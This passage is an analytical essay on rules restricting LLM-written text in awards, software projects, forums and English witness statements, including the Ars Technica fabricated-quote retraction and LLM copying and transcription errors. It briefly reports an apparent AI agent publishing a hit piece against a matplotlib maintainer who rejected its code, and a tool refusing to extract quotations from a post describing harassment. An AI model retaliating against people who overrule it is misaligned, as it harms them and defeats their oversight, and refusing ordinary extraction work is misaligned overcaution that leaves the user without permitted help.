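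By late January, according to SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026), many members had asked for help applying the rule to their nominations. In February, SFWA published guidance in its *Advocacy Corner* (2026) that keeps the rule's wording and gives examples of disqualifying and acceptable uses. A work is disqualified if an LLM created any draft language, changed the tone or style of a passage, or summarised and rewrote part of the work, or if the author pasted in LLM text. Spellcheck, "rules-based editing tools", standard rule-based software and database searches are generally acceptable. So are accessibility tools, if they do none of the disqualifying things.

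This guidance settles only some of Bernoff's cases. If the editor's suggestions contained an LLM's sentences, accepting them would disqualify the story. The Google search probably counts as a database search. But asking ChatGPT about a theme, or asking Claude to spot mannerisms, appears in neither group, since the LLM adds no words to the story. The rule still disqualifies any use "at any point during the writing process", so a scrupulous author would have to assume that both uses disqualify the story.

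A "rules-based" checker follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as flagging a repeated word. But a company can replace those instructions with an LLM in a routine update, and the button the writer clicks will look the same. SFWA seems to have foreseen this problem, since its technology committee is preparing a library of common writing tools that will explain how much each one relies on LLMs and how to turn those parts off.

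### Zig's ban on any assistance

The developers of Zig, a programming language, have stricter rules than SFWA. Zig's *Code of Conduct* applies to the project's code repository, where people report and discuss faults, and to two of its chat channels. It bans LLM-generated code and prose, as well as paraphrases of LLM text. Contributors may not use an LLM to correct spelling or grammar, to translate, or to find bugs. They also may not talk about using chatbots or share ideas from brainstorming with one, even in prose they wrote themselves.

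Zig's rule is stricter even on spelling correction, which SFWA and the New South Wales court both allow. This is because Zig's developers want to select people and use the text only as evidence about them. Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that reviewing a newcomer's first contribution often takes more work than writing the code would have. The project reviews these contributions anyway, betting that the newcomer will become a skilled and trusted colleague.

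Cro reports that most LLM-based contributions made that a bad bet. Some did not compile, and some first contributions ran to 10,000 lines. Others looked fine, and their authors said they had used no LLM, but the follow-up discussion showed that they were passing on a chatbot's mistakes. He accepts that a good contributor could in theory use LLMs. But Zig has far more applicants than it can review, so it would rather lose a few good ones than search for them. A court can't turn witnesses away like this, because it needs evidence from whoever saw the crime.

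### Named tools and described functions

Lists of named tools go out of date quickly. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, nine months before the Supreme Court of New South Wales first issued its note. Companies can also add functions to a tool without changing its name, as Microsoft did with Word and Google did with its search page.

Other institutions may also copy an outdated list. The District Court and the Local Court of New South Wales avoided this by adopting the Supreme Court's note as amended "from time to time", so any correction will apply there at once. The Land and Environment Court issued its own version in February 2025, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, which repeats the reference to Google Bard and will need a separate amendment.

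Tool names are still useful because a witness can answer "did you use ChatGPT?" more reliably than "did you use a tool that generates substantive content?" They also work well in a permission that covers a single case. When an expert applies for leave in New South Wales and identifies the program and version, that description only has to stay accurate for one report. Names also suit SFWA's planned library, since volunteers can update it without a vote on the rules.

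A rule about functions still applies when a product is renamed, and it covers a new chatbot on the day of its release. It can become outdated in a different way, because programs come to do more under the same label. "Search" meant a list of links when courts and editors first wrote exemptions for it. Rules may also need to be extended to functions that nobody thought to mention. When Willison quoted Zig's policy on 30 April 2026, it covered issue reports, code contributions and comments, including translated ones. The current text adds paraphrasing, brainstorming and bug-finding. None of the three rules mentions autocomplete, which suggests the next few words of a sentence. SFWA's ban on creating "any draft language" seems to cover it, but few authors could say afterwards which phrases they had accepted from it.

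A function labelled "grammar correction" can also change a writer's meaning. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three LLMs revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021. One of the instructions was to fix surface errors without changing the content. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. The new version still said that America was not ready, so the reason no longer supported the conclusion.

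That experiment probably overstates the risk of an ordinary grammar check. The researchers also gave the models an expert's advice on each essay, some of it about claims and evidence, so the models had conflicting instructions. Chen and Chen told the models to correct the grammar and change nothing else, and the models changed little. Still, the student's sentence would have been acceptable under a rule that permits "grammar correction" and depends only on what the writer asked for.

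It is safer to define a permitted function by its effect on the text, as the narrow definition of light editing does, than by its name in the tool. Changing a single word can still reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "benefits" replaces "drawbacks", so the writer has to check each change. A separate guide can give a dated list of familiar tools and explain how to switch off features that change more than the rule allows.

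### Second-language and disabled writers

Any limit on tools burdens some writers more than others. A person who thinks clearly in Portuguese may write halting English, and a person with dyslexia may need an hour to write a paragraph that takes a colleague ten minutes. Someone who cannot type may depend on dictation software. If the rule is meant to collect what these people know, banning their tools may prevent them from sharing it or make them look less competent than they are.

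A careful rule removes the conflict for some of these writers. Wendig pointed out that dictation software existed long before LLMs. A program that only turns speech into text leaves the speaker's wording in place. Underwood would reply that most modern dictation software also uses generative AI to tidy the transcript. She dictated her own letter, had an LLM clean up its grammar and structure, and then revised it by hand. A rule that permits dictation should therefore specify whether it also permits this tidying.

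The conflict is harder to avoid when a writer needs help with the wording itself. The usual reply is that rephrasing changes meaning, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. Human writers revising the same essays changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. If a model cut a third of the pronouns from a witness statement, it would probably remove some of the places where the witness says "I".

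Chen and Chen found that polishing by an LLM can make writers seem more distressed, a change that matters even more for victims' statements. They had people's written reactions to news stories, with ratings of how distressed each writer was, and trained a separate program to estimate distress from the text. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the reactions, with instructions to keep the meaning, the program's distress estimates rose for nearly everyone, and most for the calmest writers. The readers in this experiment were programs, so people might not be misled to the same degree. Another model, Qwen3-14B, barely altered the impression its texts gave, but a victim can't easily tell which kind of model their phone uses.

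Translation gave better results. When Chen and Chen translated their messages into German and back with dedicated translation software, 21% of the words changed, but estimates of tone, from rudeness to distress, kept 89 to 100% of their accuracy. This supports the New South Wales court's decision to exempt translation while banning rephrasing, at least for well-resourced languages and for programs that only translate. A chatbot may well also polish the text it translates.

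Writers with weak English most need a translation but are least able to check it, so they may not notice if an LLM swaps drawbacks and benefits. Zig's developers solve this by inviting contributors to post in their own language and letting readers translate. The contributor's original words stay on record, and readers know that their own translation software may have caused any odd phrase. Forums and other software projects can easily do the same, but a prize for short stories in English cannot, because its judges are partly assessing how well entrants write in English.

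SFWA's guidance allows accessibility tools only if they neither create nor transform language, which rules out help for a writer whose disability affects composition itself. Wording the rule more clearly will not remove this disadvantage. An award can justify it more easily than a court can, since nobody needs a prize to be heard.

Consulting an LLM without using its wording may be a workable compromise for many of these writers. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an LLM however they liked. About half of the 55 used it little, or only for information and advice. Their essays resembled those of people without access, and they felt just as strongly that the writing was in their own voice. Heavy users felt this far less strongly, and their essays were more often neutral on the question. Participants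 chose how much to use the LLM, so the heavy users may have held weaker opinions to begin with. All participants were native English speakers.

### Agents with access to the document

A writer who wants advice but not wording can now partly enforce that choice through software. An agent is an LLM-based program that can take actions, such as opening and changing a file. Shared documents commonly offer separate access levels for reading, commenting and editing. An agent with only reading access can report problems in a separate window but cannot change the text.

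LessWrong added access for agents in March 2026, along with its new rule. *New LessWrong Editor!* explains the permissions in a passage that Claude wrote and the moderators labelled. An agent with editing permission can insert and change text directly, while one with commenting permission can only leave comments and suggest edits, which the author accepts or rejects one at a time.

These two levels can be hard to keep separate in practice. In its instructions to agents, LessWrong tells users to grant editing permission and tells the agent to make suggestions by default. But the agent itself sets "edit" or "suggest" in each request, so only its compliance with that default keeps it from rewriting the draft. It can also add ordinary paragraphs outside the labelled blocks for LLM text, and it doesn't have to give its name.

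Commenting permission is a firmer limit, but a comment can contain a complete replacement paragraph, and an author can accept forty suggestions in a minute. LessWrong's instructions offer a better model. When a user wants feedback, the agent by default checks for controversial premises, claims that don't follow, missing considerations, misrepresented sources and unclear sentences. An author can act on all of these without using any of the agent's wording.

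None of these settings stops a writer from pasting in text that another program generated. An agent that controls the writer's browser has the same access as the writer, and the document's software may record the agent's changes as the writer's. Access settings are more useful to honest writers and the lawyers who prepare their statements. For example, a law firm that gives its drafting assistant read-only access to a witness statement can be fairly sure that the assistant has not rephrased a sentence while somebody was checking the dates.

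## Quoting LLM output, and quotations copied by an LLM

Suppose a patient sues over a chatbot's medical advice. Her witness statement has to quote the advice, which an LLM wrote. Her solicitor might use an LLM to copy a sentence from her emails into the statement, and every word of that sentence would be hers. She might also retype an LLM's description of her symptoms and present it as her own account.

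The bare rule "no AI text" works badly in all these cases. It appears to forbid quoting the advice that the case depends on. It leaves the solicitor unsure about the email, and the patient may believe that typing the description made it hers. It helps to ask separately who chose the words and who typed or copied them.

| What happened | Who chose the words | Who handled them | What the rule's purpose implies |
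|---|---|---|---|
| A person quotes an LLM in order to discuss its output | The LLM | The person | Allow it, if readers can see where the quotation starts and ends |
| An LLM copies a person's words into a document | The person quoted | The LLM | Allow it, if the copy is exact and names the right person |
| A person retypes an LLM's words as their own | The LLM | The person | Forbid it |

Quoting an LLM and retyping its words have the same entries in the two middle columns and differ only in whether the writer tells the reader that the words came from an LLM. The patient could make the retyped description honest by putting it in quotation marks and naming the chatbot, but the court would then learn what the chatbot wrote and nothing about her symptoms.

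How much quotation a rule should allow also depends on the rule's purpose. In testimony, the chatbot's advice is evidence of what the patient read, so the court needs it word for word. In an exam or a prize competition, a quoted passage doesn't show the entrant's skill, even when clearly labelled. Under SFWA's ban on pasted LLM text, a novelist who wants a chatbot character has to invent its lines. That seems reasonable, since inventing dialogue is part of what the award is for.

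### Exceptions for quoted LLM output

LessWrong's 2025 policy had an exception for posts about AI. Authors could include LLM text that fell below the site's quality standards if they labelled it as a quotation and gave some details of how they had produced it, such as the model and the prompt. The quoted text also had to be the subject of the analysis, so that human-written text could not easily replace it, and the author's own text had to say something substantive. For example, an author could quote a chatbot's strange answer to examine it, but could not quote its explanation of inflation instead of writing their own.

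The same policy let authors put any labelled LLM text in a collapsible section, which readers click to open, as long as the post made sense with the section closed. This suited people who wanted to share a long research conversation. Gwern had proposed a similar distinction, saying that a blockquote was enough for a sample posted to show what a model would write, and that the trouble came from people who slipped in LLM text as a substitute for their own work.

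The March 2026 rule requires all LLM output to go in a marked block or a collapsible section, whatever the author's reason for quoting it. One user asked how to quote somebody else's text that an LLM had probably written, since neither labelling it nor leaving it unlabelled seemed right. A moderator advised using a block and labelling it with the author's name and "suspected LLM usage". That is good advice, because readers learn exactly as much as the person quoting knows.

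The web-platform-tests project, which maintains a shared collection of tests for web browsers, has a stricter layout rule for discussions. Under its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, contributors may use LLMs to help write tests, but should keep LLM text out of the main text of problem reports, descriptions of changes and replies. Any such text needs a clear label and a collapsible section. A blockquote is enough for one paragraph or less, presumably because readers can easily see where it ends.

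LessWrong's blocks are much less conspicuous. A header names the model, the text appears in a sans-serif font instead of the site's usual serif, and a small mark closes the block. The moderators disagreed about this design in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Habryka, who had advocated the font change, said that the goal was "not to make readers constantly aware what they are looking at". He wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, and feared that an obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it. Raemon, who was more worried about LLM text damaging the site's culture, wanted the blocks to look like blockquotes so that someone skimming would not mistake them for the author's own words.

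Several readers made that mistake. The announcement contained a long block by Claude, and some readers thought only the block's opening lines were LLM text. One was about to complain that the announcement broke its own rule. Another read the site through a feed reader, which dropped the marking. Gwern had tried a similar change of font for editorial insertions on gwern.net, but he often failed to notice it, so he switched to a monospaced font.

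Raemon's design is better for a human-only rule, because a reader who misses the marking will treat the LLM's sentences as the author's testimony, which the rule exists to prevent. But Habryka had reason to worry about discouraging authors. One commenter was glad that the blocks were subtle enough for people to use without hesitation, "because then I'll know who to ignore", and another reported mostly skipping them. If readers skip marked text, authors have a reason not to mark it, whatever the marking looks like. A practical precaution is to put a label in ordinary words at both ends of the quotation, since words are less likely than fonts to be lost when the text is copied or shown in a feed reader.

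### The Ars Technica retraction

The technology news site Ars Technica allowed AI-generated material only if its writers labelled it clearly and presented it for demonstration. In February 2026 it published text written by an LLM as quotations from a real person.

The person was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He had rejected a code contribution from an apparent AI agent, and a blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. Ars Technica covered the story on Friday 13 February, with quotations it attributed to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of them: "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Those words weren't in the blog, though they sound like something a worried programmer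 might write.

Ars Technica withdrew the article, on the same day according to 404 Media. On 15 February its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note admitting to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and apologising to readers and to Shambaugh. "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," he wrote. A review of the site's recent work had found no other cases.

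The note did not explain how the quotations got into the article, but Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, did on Bluesky. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) sets out his account. Edwards was finishing the story while ill in bed with a fever. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. From that conversation he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words, and did not check the quotations against the blog. By the end of the month he had lost his job, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

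Before Edwards gave his account, Shambaugh guessed at a different cause in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, so he supposed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. Giving the chatbot the text would solve that problem, but by Edwards's account ChatGPT already had the text. The error may not have been a failure to copy accurately, because Edwards had asked ChatGPT about the refusal, not for quotations.

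Edwards also emphasised that he and his co-author had written the article's text themselves. He was presumably sincere, but the quotations were part of the article, and their wording came from ChatGPT. His co-author, who by Edwards's account had no role in the error, could have declared in good faith, but wrongly, that the piece contained no LLM-written text.

Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* asked why nobody at Ars Technica had checked the quotations against the source. The post considered a ban on LLM tools the most obvious response but hard to maintain, and argued that publications need better ways to confirm that their reporting is accurate, whichever tools their reporters use.

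Ordinary editing is a poor substitute for that comparison. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotations. Editors look for sentences that need work, so they may miss an invented quotation that reads fluently.

### Why a model asked to copy may paraphrase

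When an LLM writes a reply, it normally produces a quotation piece by piece, like any other text, rather than duplicating the stored characters as a word processor's copy command does. Having the source in its input makes the correct next piece much more likely, but the LLM can still produce a synonym or a more usual phrasing instead.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined these choices one at a time, comparing the model's score for the correct piece of text with its score for the highest-scoring alternative. The correct piece usually scored much higher, and the errors occurred where the two scores were close. Some models substituted a plausible but wrong piece. One, for example, wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in a string of random characters. Others stopped too early or continued past the end of the passage.

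In the same experiments, the small model Qwen3-8B reproduced 77% of the requested passages from scientific articles exactly, but only 16% of contract clauses. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 56% of the clauses. The contract task also required finding the right clauses and fitting them into a structured format, so some of the failures probably came from those steps. Further training on the task raised Qwen3-8B's contract score to 96%, which suggests that models can learn to copy reliably but don't all do so by default.

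Repetition in the source makes copying harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model keeps its place by looking for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and continuing with whatever came next. If the source contains several similar passages, the model may continue from the wrong one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all miscopied many long artificial strings that the researchers had filled with repeats. Ordinary prose repeats itself far less, but contracts contain a lot of near-identical wording, and an interview transcript may too if the interview keeps going back over the same few minutes.

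Language models can copy plain text very accurately. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a test in which two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, copied 500 passages of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) without a mistake. The researchers had chosen prompts that worked well for copying. A writer is more likely to ask for "the main points, with quotations", which leaves open whether the quotations must be word for word.

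Models differ widely in how they respond to such a request. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, asked several models to extract parents' concerns from synthetic interviews, drawing on the parents' own words. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 38 of its 40 quotations verbatim, but GPT-5.4 gave only 15 of 32. Ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4's share from 47% to 59%, so the other 41% of its quotations differed in more than punctuation. The prompt did not say that quotations must be exact, and a stricter one might well have produced better results.

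*Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal narratives with LLM revisions of them on 13 markers of style. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average change by about a third, but the change was still close to what statisticians conventionally call a large effect. This is only indirect evidence that models drift towards standard phrasing when they quote, because rewriting is a different task from copying.

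An LLM has also done well with real interviews. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports a check on 21 of the 273 quotations the LLM picked out, and all 21 were in the data. A writer who uses a recent model and asks clearly for exact quotations may get few errors, but still needs to check each quotation to find any that are wrong.

### Checking a quotation

The following procedure works for a quotation copied by an LLM, a colleague or the writer.

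1. **Keep the source.** Save a dated copy of the page, email or transcript before quoting from it, because web pages change. One reader of Shambaugh's blog had wondered whether the false quotations came from an earlier version of his post.
2. **Compare the strings exactly.** Search the saved source for the quotation, using a text editor or a short program. It is fine to standardise spaces, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks first. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, check the words on each side of it separately and make sure that they occur in that order. An LLM should not do the comparing, because it may report a match that isn't there.
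3. **Treat any changed word as a failure.** "I thought he had a knife" shares five of its six words with "I think he had a knife", so a program that scores similarity might pass it, but the witness may no longer seem to believe it. Replace a failed quotation by pasting from the source, not by asking the model to try again.
4. **Read the passage around it.** The words "he had a knife" appear exactly in "I never said he had a knife". Check also who was speaking, and whether they were quoting somebody else.

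Software can instantly compare quotations with their source, but a person has to judge whether the selection is fair. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports that an LLM's extracts from discussion transcripts had a strict hallucination rate of 1.2%. The error rate rose to 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and remarks by the facilitator that the LLM had wrongly included. An exact search would catch the partial matches, but a person would have to catch the facilitator's remarks, since they really are in the transcript.

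Better tools could make some of these errors impossible. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes a session in which New York Times staff explained how they constrain their AI tools so that unsupported claims cannot appear as verified ones. To apply this to quotations, a developer could have the LLM return only the start and end positions of a passage and use ordinary software to copy the text between them. The LLM might still choose a misleading passage, but it could not alter the wording.

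A person can check a quotation by comparing it with its source. No similar procedure can establish who wrote a text, because authorship depends on how the words were produced, and there is usually no record of that to compare the text with.

An exact match therefore shows that the words were already in the source, so an LLM that copied them did not choose them. It doesn't show that a person wrote the source, since an accurately quoted blog post may itself be LLM output. Nor does a mismatch show whether a person or an LLM changed the wording, because both can make mistakes when copying.

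### Removing quotations before screening

Quoted LLM output also distorts detector results. If a 1,200-word essay about chatbots includes 300 words of LLM output in marked blocks and the author wrote the other 900, a perfect detector will correctly classify 25% of the essay as LLM-written. To show whether the author broke the rule, the detector must be run on the essay without the marked quotations, where it will correctly find no LLM text.

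Suppose that a forum rejects any post that scores above 20%. If it screens whole documents, it will reject this essay, although the author labelled all the LLM output. It will accept another 1,200-word essay with 180 unlabelled LLM-written words, because that one scores 15%. Authors would soon learn not to label LLM output, since labelling it doesn't prevent rejection.

Quotations from people cause the opposite error. A reviewer might write 600 words about a novel and quote another 600 from it. If an LLM wrote 150 of the reviewer's 600 words, a perfect detector would report 12.5% for the whole review and 25% for the reviewer's part. The screener should therefore remove every quotation, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

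LessWrong's moderators seem to exclude marked blocks from their automated screening, since they recommended using one to stop suspected LLM text from getting a post rejected. But writers could use any such exemption to hide LLM text, for example by putting an LLM's paragraph in quotation marks and attributing it to an invented expert. The screener should check quotations attributed to people against their sources before exempting them, and screen any that fail the check.

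Marked LLM output doesn't need that check, because the writer has already disclosed it, but it does need some limit on length. If a writer marks 1,100 words of a 1,200-word post, only 100 are left to screen. That is little text for a real detector to judge, and the post is hardly human-written even if those words pass. LessWrong's 2025 requirement that a post make sense with its collapsible sections closed would exclude most posts like that without setting a percentage.

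## Transcription, dictation and translation

When a witness dictates a statement into a phone, software turns the speech into text, and that software now often contains an LLM. The witness still chose every word, so the statement is the witness's own, as it would be if a clerk had written it down.

That holds only if the software wrote what the witness said. Anyone can check a quotation from an email by searching the email, but checking a quotation from speech requires a recording. Many programs also drop hesitations, correct grammar and turn a rambling answer into tidy paragraphs, often in one pass and without showing the unedited transcript.

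### One spoken answer in five versions

Suppose a supplier sues a customer over an unpaid bill. Her solicitor records an interview and asks what happened when she went to see him. She replies:

> So, um, we was in the, the back office, me and Karen, and he says, he goes, you'll get your money by Friday. I think Friday. And I weren't, I wasn't happy, like, because he'd said that before. Oh, and Dave come in before that, sorry, he come in about the van.

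A verbatim transcript contains all of this, stumbles included. A program that removes only the fillers and false starts produces:

> So we was in the back office, me and Karen, and he says, you'll get your money by Friday. I think Friday. And I wasn't happy, because he'd said that before. Oh, and Dave come in before that, he come in about the van.

Every remaining word is hers, in the order she said it. A judge loses a little, because hesitation can show how sure a witness is, but here she stumbled over details that nobody is likely to dispute. Next the program mends the grammar:

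> Karen and I were in the back office, and he said, "You'll get your money by Friday." I think it was Friday. I wasn't happy, because he'd said that before. Dave came in before that, about the van.

Changing "we was" to "we were" does no harm to the facts. The two words added to "I think Friday" might. She meant that she wasn't certain which day the customer had promised, but "I think it was Friday" could also mean that the meeting took place on a Friday. The program then puts the events in the order they happened:

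> Dave came in first, about the van. Karen and I were in the back office, and he said, "You'll get your money by Friday." I think it was Friday. I wasn't happy, because he'd said that before.

Nearly all the words have survived, yet Dave now seems to have made the promise. Finally, the program rephrases the passage:

> Following a brief visit from Dave regarding the van, the customer assured Karen and me that we would receive payment by Friday. I was concerned, as he had given similar assurances on previous occasions.

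This version sounds the least like the witness, although its style is the closest to that of a witness statement. It names the right man again, but it drops her doubt about the day, turns a remark into an assurance, and changes "before" to several occasions. In a dispute about a promise to pay, the customer's lawyer would want to ask her about the word "assured", which she never used.

The table compares these versions with LessWrong's rule and two declarations that the Civil Justice Council has suggested for English witness statements. In February 2026 the Council proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. In October 2026 it recommended that witnesses declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance.

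| What the program did | LessWrong, March 2026 | Council's proposal, February 2026 | Council's recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed verbatim | Human-written | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removed fillers | Human-written | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Mended grammar | Human-written (light editing) | Unclear | Breach if the meaning changes |
| Reordered | Human-written, on a moderator's reading | Probable breach (altering) | Breach, because the promise changes hands |
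| Rephrased | LLM output | Breach (rephrasing) | Breach, because the doubt disappears |

No court has applied either declaration, so the last two columns are based only on the declarations' wording. A stricter rule that let an LLM correct only spelling, punctuation and single words would not allow the grammar correction, because it added two words to a three-word sentence.

### Witness statements in England and Wales

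Practice Direction 57AC adds detail to the English "own words" requirement for trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. A witness confirms that the statement sets out only personal knowledge and recollection, "in my own words", and a lawyer who helped prepare it certifies that it complies. If it doesn't, the court can strike it out, order a new draft, award costs against the party or make the witness give the evidence orally.

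A solicitor can still take primary responsibility for drafting a statement in the witness's own words, but the content must come only from the record of the interview. A solicitor who needs more detail should ask an open question rather than propose a sentence for the witness to approve.

That last requirement matters for transcripts. Suppose the solicitor had asked "Did he promise to pay by Friday?" and the supplier had answered "Yeah". An LLM that converts questions and answers into a narrative would write "He promised to pay by Friday". The LLM added no facts and the supplier agreed to all of them, but only a verbatim transcript would show that the word "promise" came from her solicitor.

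In its February consultation, the Civil Justice Council classed transcription as an "administrative" use of AI that needs no declaration. The New South Wales court had in effect done the same by excluding transcription from its definition. But the Council also reported a suggestion that using AI even to help with transcription might contravene Practice Direction 57AC. One possible basis is that the direction calls for a record or notes "made by" the party's lawyers, and a lawyer might argue that a program's transcript isn't one. The argument looks weak, since the direction also accepts any "durable record" of an interview, and a solicitor who records and transcribes an interview is surely making such a record.

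The Council was less consistent about grammar. It listed grammar correction beside transcription as administrative, but then wrote that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar of a witness's account would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. It added that lawyers might make such improvements themselves. The two passages leave it unclear whether a solicitor may use AI to correct an error such as "we was".

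The Council also noted that no general rule requires a lawyer to check what an automatic transcription tool has written. It thought AI-prepared statements could mislead unless someone is required to keep the notes or audio of the interview. Practice Direction 57AC partly addresses this by directing lawyers to record interviews as fully and accurately as possible and to keep the record. But a written note is enough, and the direction covers only trials in the Business and Property Courts. A solicitor who discards the audio and keeps a program's tidied notes may have complied, though nobody can then check the notes against what the witness said.

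Lawyers' organisations broadly supported the proposed declaration but found it vague. The law firm CMS quotes the Bar Council's warning that many AI tools enhance text or suggest changes, so the result may not be in the witness's own words. The Law Society wanted guidance on what "producing" a statement with AI means. CMS advised lawyers not to use AI to prepare witness statements until guidance appeared, which, taken literally, would also rule out transcription. In small claims, where the requirements are looser, the AI-based law firm Garfield AI had already prepared the witness statements for a case it won at trial in May 2026.

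The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected to the declaration itself. It agreed that AI should do no more to a trial statement than correct spelling or grammar, Legal Futures reported, but pointed out that the documents a witness relies on may be AI-generated. In the middle of the year, the Council's working group was still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already gave enough protection, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026).

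The final report of 29 October 2026 favoured a declaration but changed its wording. The February version listed things that AI must not do to the evidence, while the new one concerns AI's effect on the statement. Legal Futures reported that the working group stressed its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the declaration would not bar any particular tool.

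For transcription this is a sensible change, since an accurate transcript is acceptable whichever program made it. It also relies more on the witness's signature. If the program inserts a sentence that nobody spoke, AI has generated part of the substance and the declaration is false, even though the solicitor asked only for a transcript and the witness may have signed in good faith. Because the new declaration covers "substantive content", it could also allow a rephrasing that leaves the facts intact. That would conflict with the working group's stated purpose of ensuring that witnesses give evidence in their own words.

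The word "influenced" has caused more trouble than "generated". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry it could cover even routine preparation and research. A solicitor might plan an interview around a chronology that an LLM compiled. The supplier might refresh her memory from meeting minutes that a note-taking program wrote at the time. The declaration is about a statement prepared "through the use of" an AI tool, so a court could reasonably decide that old minutes don't count. The chronology is a harder case because it may determine which questions the solicitor asks.

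The declaration is still only a recommendation. The Council has asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to write a new practice direction, one of 15 recommendations in the report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. On 17 November, Dolan and Hill were still suggesting, as a "quick change", that the statement of truth should cover AI. So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that a judge had by then told expert witnesses to be open about using AI, but the instruction did not cover people describing what they saw.

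### Dictated posts on LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators hadn't considered dictation when they wrote their March 2026 rule, though some of the forum's authors depend on it. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, Neel Nanda said he gives Google's Gemini the audio of his dictated drafts, samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He asked whether he would have to put a whole post in an LLM block. Another author, two-thirds of the way through a long series that they dictated and Claude cleaned up, said they would be "very sad" to have to label all of it.

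A commenter asked this author what "clean up" meant, since it usually means removing "um"s and stutters. The author replied that it was mostly that, but that they would need to check the exact details. Another person who dictates said they reword things, change their mind, go back to add to an earlier section and leave themselves notes, and that an LLM helps with all of it. They were asked what the LLM did with this material, but did not answer in that part of the discussion.

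So authors used one phrase for anything from the supplier's second version to possibly her fifth, and at least one could not say offhand where their own posts fell.

A moderator replied that LLM transcription was "a completely different use-case" and that authors would not need an LLM block if the editing after transcription was light. The moderator also thought structural edits were fine, such as an LLM's suggestion to move a section. That is reasonable for an essay, whose author can immediately see whether the argument still works. But in the supplier's account, moving one sentence changed who had promised to pay. Nanda proposed that the rule should cover text "written or dictated by a human", provided his LLM's editing and his own together counted as light. The moderator thought this was reasonable.

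Another moderator checked the finished posts instead and found that the ones Nanda had linked all scored 0.0 on the site's detector. That score shows that the text resembles human writing, but not that it matches the recording, which the detector never receives. Because the LLM is also given samples of Nanda's past writing, any word it substitutes is likely to be one he might have used, which makes the change harder for him to notice when he rereads the draft.

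One participant suggested separate labels for different kinds of LLM involvement, including "LLM transcribed". This would be more informative to readers than a single LLM label, as long as authors used it only for text that the LLM had transcribed without rewording. Authors who have an LLM turn audio directly into finished text can't easily check this, because they have no plain transcript to compare it with.

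### Words that nobody said

Classing transcription as administrative also assumes that the transcript is accurate. Modern speech recognition programs often write text piece by piece, as an LLM does, and choose each piece using both the sound and the text so far. The sound mostly determines the choice when the speech is clear, but if the speaker pauses or the recording is poor, the program may continue with whatever usually follows the text so far.

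*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, invented text. The study used recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and the problem was worse for people whose recordings contained more silence. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false claims about people.

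The 1% rate applies to short segments, and an interview contains many of them. If each segment independently had a 1% chance of containing an invention, an interview of 100 segments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The tests date from 2023, so applying either figure to a current program would require measuring it again.

Invented content was still reaching official records in 2026. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, on tools that social workers use. In one case, an AI-generated summary falsely stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. A single case can't show how often this happens. Because the error was in a summary, the program may have transcribed the conversation correctly and introduced the error when condensing it.

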